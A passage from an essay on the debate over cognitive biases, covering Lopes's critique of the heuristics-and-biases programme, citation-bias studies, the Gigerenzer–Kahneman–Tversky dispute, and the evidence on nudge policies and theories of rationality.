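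### A change of emphasis

Lopes thought the 1974 *Science* article was part of the answer. Tversky and Kahneman promise in the introduction to show that "people rely on a limited number of heuristic principles", but in the closing discussion they write that the article "has been concerned with cognitive biases". She considered the second description the accurate one, although the experiments were better evidence about heuristics than about biases.

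The article's contents support her point. It covers three heuristics and, by Lejarraga and Hertwig's count, 13 systematic errors, which Tversky and Kahneman observed in 18 tasks. But the shift is less sly than the two quotations make it look. The subtitle is "Heuristics and Biases", and errors were Tversky and Kahneman's main evidence that people use heuristics at all, so they were bound to describe many of them. Still, someone who remembers only the examples will remember many mistakes and hardly any cases of a heuristic giving the right answer.

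Lopes also objected to the evaluative language in scientific articles. Gigerenzer quotes examples from a 1971 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, including "a multitude of sins", "indefensible" and "ludicrous". The paper was about research psychologists, who expected far too much from small samples when they planned and interpreted experiments, but Gigerenzer presents the words as descriptions of people's intuitions in general. Harsh words are easier to justify when applied to these psychologists, because they had studied statistics and relied on it in their work.

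A passage in the *Science* article shows both a fair use of such language and how quickly it can be applied more widely. Flight instructors had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after criticism for a rough one, and concluded that praise does harm and criticism helps. But the quality of a landing depends partly on chance, so an unusually good or bad one tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever the instructor says. Tversky and Kahneman called the instructors' belief an "erroneous and harmful conclusion". That description is fair, since the belief was wrong and may well have harmed trainees whose instructors stopped praising them. They then argued that it is part of "the human condition" that chance alone will usually reward people for punishing others. The reasoning is sound, but the passage generalizes from a conversation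 with some flight instructors to humanity in about three sentences.

Tversky and Kahneman rarely, if ever, called people irrational. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman complained about being credited with showing that human choices are irrational, when the research had shown only that the economists' model of a rational agent describes people badly. This is a fair account of what the experiments can support. But the two wrote for decades about fallacies, illusions and errors, so they had little reason to be surprised when readers concluded that people are irrational.

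### What other writers gained

Lopes found that about 20 per cent of the citations of the *Science* article came from outside psychology, and that every one of those used it to support the unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers. She found this odd, because lawyers, economists and political scientists are normally suspicious of experiments on student volunteers. Yet they rarely mentioned that this evidence came from a laboratory, and they presented human incompetence as "a fact, like gravity". She called this "a great trick", because the studies kept their scientific authority even after their experimental details had been dropped.

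Her count doesn't show how psychologists cited the article, so it can't establish that outsiders were worse. There is some reason to think they weren't. Lejarraga and Hertwig quote several psychologists who wrote that people "generally" ignore base rates or that studies had shown this "repeatedly". In 1980 Maya Bar-Hillel called the genuineness, robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy "matters of established fact". Her article doesn't mention Edwards's finding that people stay too close to their starting probabilities, which she had dismissed in a technical report three years earlier as "a fluke of the paradigm". Yet in her own intercom version of the cab problem, people had made considerable use of the base rate. So psychologists had already dropped some of the qualifications before the claim reached people outside the field.

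In 1996 the economist John Conlisk listed 22 human failings in a single sentence, which Gigerenzer quotes. Conlisk wrote that people "misunderstand statistical independence", "ignore relevant information" and "use irrelevant information", among other things, and he ended the list with "and more". Each item summarises real experiments. But the sentence doesn't indicate how often people do any of these things, and a reader could easily take it to mean that they do them all the time.

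Lopes argued that outside authors received "secondary gains" from spreading the message. Her examples suggest some of these gains. Writers who treat incompetence as an established fact can rely on the authority of an experiment without defending its questions or its choice of subjects. A business school that trains executives benefits when a magazine describes executives' decision-making skills as "often rudimentary".

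Gigerenzer adds a later case, an article that Deutsche Bank's research department published after the 2008 financial crisis. It offered 17 cognitive biases as possible causes of the crisis and asked in its title whether people are more like Homer Simpson than *Homo economicus*. In 2017 the bank agreed to pay $7.2 billion over its conduct before the crisis, which had included misleading investors. Attributing the crisis to everybody's biases was convenient for the bank, but the explanation could also be partly true, because biases may have made investors easier to mislead.

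### Which studies people cite

If researchers favoured findings of poor judgement, they should have cited them more often. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach checked this in 1984. Beach had co-written the favourable review of 1967, so he wasn't a neutral party. They searched the journals from 1972 to 1981 and found 84 experimental studies that compared people's judgements with a norm. People did badly in 47 of these studies and well in 37. The studies of poor performance had been cited 27.8 times each on average, and the studies of good performance 4.7 times.

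These averages understate the effect on a reader. People did well in 44 per cent of the studies, but those studies received only 12 per cent of the citations. The 37 studies, with an average of 4.7 citations each, received 174 in total, compared with about 1,307 for the others. Someone who judged human competence by the studies they saw cited most often would be relying on the availability heuristic, and would get a badly distorted answer.

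Evans (1984), in *In defense of the citation bias in the judgment literature*, replied that the two researchers had left out studies of deductive reasoning, where he thought they would have struggled to find enough articles reporting good logical performance to make a comparison. This is a reasonable point about the overall verdict on human reasoning, which looks worse if one includes deduction. People mostly fail at deductive tasks, though not always, as the version of Wason's task with stamps and envelopes showed. But Evans's point doesn't explain why favourable results drew so few citations among studies of probability and judgement.

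*Is There a Citation Bias in the Judgment and Decision Literature?* (Robins and Craik, 1993) reopened the question. The 1984 figures call for caution because a few famous papers can dominate an average. Suppose five of the 47 studies of poor performance had 1,000 citations between them. The other 42 would then average 7.3, not very far above the 4.7 for studies of good performance. In that case, researchers would have been citing a few papers heavily, most likely ones by Tversky and Kahneman, while showing only a mild general preference for studies of poor performance.

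The more recent counts are far more lopsided, but they compare only single papers. Lejarraga and Hertwig counted citations up to August 2020 for two pairs of publications:

| Favourable publication | Critical publication | Database | Citations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Peterson and Beach, 1967 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | Scopus | 497 v. 15,159 | 1 to 31 |
| Peterson and Beach, 1967 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | Google Scholar | 1,165 v. 37,331 | 1 to 32 |
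| Edwards and colleagues, 1965 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1972 | Google Scholar | 214 v. 5,815 | 1 to 27 |

Lejarraga and Hertwig use these figures to show how completely one research programme replaced the other, and the figures do show that. Gigerenzer also calls the gap a citation bias, which he regards as a form of confirmation bias, but that doesn't follow from the counts. The 1974 article is short, appeared in a journal that scientists of every kind read, and introduced three ideas that other researchers could use. Critics have to cite it too, and Gigerenzer has done so many times. A fair test would compare papers that differ in little but their results, and the 1984 study comes closer to that than the two famous pairs do.

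Gigerenzer has better evidence when he looks at what particular authors leave out. Sher, McKenzie and others had shown by 2006 that a speaker's choice of words can carry useful information. He says that books such as Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) and Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* continued to treat framing effects as biases without mentioning this research, which would leave their readers unaware of the dispute.

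Similar complaints have come up in social psychology. In 2004 Joachim Krueger and David Funder accused their field of paying too much attention to what people do wrong. Kruger and Savitsky (2004) saw "some truth" in this but answered that the field was much less preoccupied with problems than the critics supposed, and that the harm they feared was mostly imaginary.

Lopes's charge is strongest where it concerns lost qualifications. Her own count, Conlisk's list and the statements about base rates all show writers turning "people make this error under these conditions" into "people make this error". Evidence from the 1970s gives some support to the charge that researchers cite findings of poor reasoning more often, although it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance came from the results themselves and how much from the fame of a few papers. Her account of why opinion changed needs the most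 correction. She wrote that the experimental results did not require the change at all, and that researchers had simply begun to emphasise some results over others, but the experiments had also changed, and people did worse on the new ones.

### Illusions that disappear

The critics also used slogans. In February 1990 Gigerenzer gave a talk at Stanford, where Tversky worked, on how to make cognitive illusions disappear. As Gigerenzer remembers it, the psychologist Lee Ross introduced him by saying that before Tversky came, "we believed that people were rational", and that Tversky had shown otherwise. So at least one eminent colleague thought the research supported the general verdict.

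Gigerenzer opens the published version by claiming that most of the supposed errors break no law of probability. His examples are overconfidence, the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. These are three of the best-known errors but a small part of the list, so the claim about "most" errors would need support from the rest.

"Disappear" is also too strong for overconfidence, which sometimes turned into underconfidence, and for base-rate neglect, which only weakened. It fits the conjunction fallacy better, though the fallacy returned in some of Hertwig's experiments with Kahneman. In 2024 Gigerenzer wrote that the conjunction and base-rate errors "largely" disappear, which is closer to the evidence.

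Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in 1996 with *On the reality of cognitive illusions*. They accused him of misrepresenting their theoretical position and ignoring important evidence, and quoted his remarks that "biases are not biases" and that heuristics "are meant to explain what does not exist". They also argued that judgements of frequency can be badly and systematically biased, so asking "how many" does not always remove the bias. Gigerenzer replied that they had misrepresented him too, because he had proposed models that predict when frequency judgements will and won't be accurate.

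Both complaints are partly justified. Kahneman and Tversky had written that heuristics are often useful and that people also use other procedures, though someone who knew only Gigerenzer's summary might not guess this. Gigerenzer did have models that predict errors, including errors on quiz questions where a good cue fails. But he chose the title, and a reader who took it literally would have come away with roughly the view that Kahneman and Tversky attributed to him. Gigerenzer, an opponent recalling the Stanford talk 34 years later, says Tversky announced in the discussion afterwards that he had no theory, only empirical generalisations, and therefore nothing that anyone could refute. If that is accurate, it was a little strange for Tversky to object six years later that a critic had got the theory wrong.

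Gigerenzer's history of the dispute has weaknesses of the kind he finds in others. He notes that Tversky and Kahneman failed to cite a "contradicting" result from Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget, who had shown that 12-year-olds understand that a subset can't be larger than the whole set. The result doesn't contradict Tversky and Kahneman, because they had never claimed that adults don't know the rule, only that people who know it often fail to apply it.

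Gigerenzer also groups Tversky and Kahneman's research with studies of priming, in which subtle cues are supposed to change behaviour without people noticing. In a famous study, students walked more slowly after sorting words associated with old age. Other researchers couldn't reproduce this, and Kahneman, who had praised such studies in his 2011 book, wrote an open letter urging priming researchers to face the problem. Gigerenzer discusses this episode when he asks whether cognitive biases are replicable. But anchoring and framing don't depend on that kind of priming, and they have replicated much better. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 published findings with more than 6,000 people. It clearly reproduced ten, including anchoring and the framing problem about saving 600 people from a disease. The two clear failures were both priming studies.

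None of this is unusual in a long quarrel, and Cohen had expected it. When commentators found his 1981 article too contentious, he answered that people who accuse others of fallacies can't complain when they are similarly accused.

### From biases to policy

The general verdict matters most when governments act on it. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, proposed in *Nudge* that governments and employers should arrange choices so that people tend to choose well. A nudge steers people without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The standard example is a pension scheme that enrols new employees automatically but lets them leave. They called this approach libertarian paternalism. Britain set up a "nudge unit" to apply it, and President Obama put Sunstein in charge of reviewing federal regulations.

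Gigerenzer sets out the argument behind it as follows:

1. Experiments have shown that people's intuitions are systematically biased.
2. The biases are stubborn, and education can do little about them.
3. The biases may cost people money, health or happiness.
4. Governments should therefore nudge people towards better choices.

The second step is to claim that the errors are hard to correct. Defenders of nudging have tended to stress this, because if a short course could correct an error, there would be less reason to steer people around it for the rest of their lives. Kahneman described the intuitive system of the mind as "not readily educable", and Thaler said that "our ability to de-bias people is quite limited". Writers often support this claim by comparing biases to visual illusions. *Nudge* reproduces a drawing by Roger Shepard of two tables whose tops look quite different in shape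 but are identical.

Training can greatly reduce at least one important bias. Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Only 21 per cent could work it out from the probabilities, but 87 per cent could after learning to turn the probabilities into counts of women. In another study, a two-hour course raised college students' share of correct answers from 10 to 90 per cent, and they did just as well three months later.

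Measuring Shepard's tables doesn't make them look the same, but it stops you from ordering the wrong size of tablecloth. In the same way, a trained gynaecologist may still feel that a positive test means cancer but give the patient the right figure. For policy, the answer matters more than the feeling. The training studies leave open whether doctors will convert the figures to natural frequencies on a busy day without a prompt, and natural frequencies don't help with other problems, such as putting off saving for a pension.

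There is little evidence for the third step, as the search for actual losses from incoherence showed. The argument also has to assume that whoever designs the nudge knows which choice is better and that the nudge will work, though Gigerenzer's version states neither assumption.

Gigerenzer cites a meta-analysis of 212 nudge studies, which found a small to medium effect on average but also signs that researchers had not published disappointing results. When other researchers corrected for this, they found no remaining evidence of a benefit in any area. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining the complete records of two American nudge units, which covered 126 trials and 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published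 in academic journals. That effect is small, but a reworded letter costs so little that it may still be worth sending.

A nudge can also appear to work because the wrong outcome is measured. Countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object (opt-out) have many more registered donors than countries that ask people to sign up (opt-in). But Gigerenzer reports a comparison of 17 rich countries with opt-out systems and 18 with opt-in systems that found no difference in the number of organs donated. Spain has the highest donation rate in the world, and its rate rose substantially only after the government paid for hospital infrastructure, built a transplant network and trained staff to talk to families. The example counts less against Thaler and Sunstein because they recommend, in the 2021 edition of their book, asking people directly whether they want to be donors.

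The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman made a broader case against these policies in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They reject the standard behavioural economists use to call choices mistaken. They argue that people have incomplete and changing preferences, which they work out as they go along, and that this isn't irrational. Suppose someone plans in January to give up cake and eats some in February. The conflict between the two preferences doesn't show which is the person's true one. An official who favours the January preference is making a value judgement that bias research can't settle.

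Even an official who knew what people truly wanted would need to know how their biases interact and how they already manage them. Biases can offset each other. Imagine a smoker who gives future illness only half the weight it deserves by the smoker's own standards, but who also thinks the illness twice as likely as it is. These errors cancel out, so the smoker smokes exactly as much as a perfectly informed and patient person with the same tastes. A policy that corrects only the impatience would leave this smoker worse off. Many people have found ways to manage their own weaknesses, for example by not keeping cake in the house, so an official who adds another restraint may restrict them too much. Officials also have biases and career interests of their own.

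Defenders of nudging answer that choices have to be presented in some way. A pension scheme must either include or exclude employees who never reply, and a canteen has to put some dish first. They add that people who know what they want lose little, since a nudge is easy to refuse. Thaler and Sunstein also say that they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so they don't mean to impose an official's tastes. Nudging doesn't rule out teaching either, because a pension scheme can enrol employees automatically and also explain the choice to them.

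This is a good defence of having defaults, but the designer still has to decide which default to pick. The designer could ask a sample of employees to make an active choice, then give the others whatever most of the sample chose. Doing so requires believing only that many people leave forms unanswered, not that they break the conjunction rule or misjudge the letter R. The best case for nudging therefore depends much less on the general verdict of irrationality than its supporters have often suggested, and it would survive if the critics were right about most of the famous experiments. More intrusive policies that override people's active choices do need evidence that those choices were mistakes, and Rizzo and Whitman's objections are much harder to answer there.

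### Whether the two sides disagree

Samuels and colleagues, who called these disputes the "rationality wars", thought there was very little to fight about. They argued that the conflict came from each side attacking the other's rhetorical flourishes rather than its core claims. As examples of such flourishes, they pointed to writers who described human beings as "uniformly probability-blind" and to others who announced that the illusions vanish.

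On one account, the core claims of the heuristics-and-biases programme are that people's judgements regularly depart from appropriate norms on many problems, and that heuristics explain many of these departures. The opposing side, on that account, includes evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby, together with Gigerenzer. They hold that natural selection gave the mind many specialised systems, some of which reason well about probability when they receive the right kind of information. Our ancestors could remember that 3 of their last 20 hunts had succeeded, but they never read that a hunt had a 15 per cent chance of success. On this theory, people should therefore do better with counts than with percentages.

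The two sets of claims are compatible. Cosmides and Tooby's experiment with the disease problem even depends on the earlier research, because nobody can show that counts improve people's answers unless the answers were poor to begin with. Tversky and Kahneman also have no reason to deny the improvement, since they had found a similar one themselves in the heart-attack survey.

Gigerenzer replied that the three philosophers had "missed the very point". In his summary, they thought the two sides were arguing over whether the glass of rationality was half empty or half full, when the dispute was about what is in the glass. The two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning, and measuring how often people break a rule cannot settle whether they ought to follow it.

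He is a little unfair to them, since they devoted the last part of their paper to disagreements they considered genuine. But the wording of their first core claim, that people depart from *appropriate* norms, supports him, and Samuels and colleagues ask the reader to "grant for the time being" that some of the answers really are mistaken. Critics such as Levi and Birnbaum had refused to grant that for the cab problem, and Lopes refused to grant it more generally. In 1992 she rejected the assumption that people would stop violating the rules if they knew the right rule and someone else did the calculations. Some people understand the rule and still don't accept it, as Slovic and Tversky had found with Allais's problem.

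How much the sides agree therefore depends on the problem. On the disease test, they agree about the norm, because Gigerenzer also marks answers by Bayes's rule, and the remaining question is how best to help people follow it. On the Linda problem, both sides accept the conjunction rule but disagree about how people understood the question. They disagree about the standard itself for the probability of single events and the rules of rational choice, and the peace proposal does little to resolve those disputes.

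In 2025 pluralists proposed another way to end the dispute, with policy in mind. They think Gigerenzer and his opponents are both wrong to expect one discipline to define rationality for every purpose. Following the Spanish philosopher Gustavo Bueno, they distinguish concepts, which are precise tools within a particular science, from ideas, which cut across the sciences and belong to none of them. They treat "consistent with probability theory" and "successful in a given environment" as two concepts of rationality. Each is useful in its own domain, and neither can be used to refute the other. Unlike Samuels and his colleagues, the pluralists accept that the two standards are often incompatible.

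Their example is retirement saving. Automatic enrolment helps people who put off joining. A rule of thumb, such as saving 15 per cent of one's pay or at least enough to get the employer's full contribution, helps those who want to decide for themselves. Matching payments give everyone a reason to save. A government can use all three without first deciding which theory of rationality is correct. But it still has to decide whether an employee who opts out to spend the money now is making a mistake, and the answer can depend on which standard of rationality it applies.
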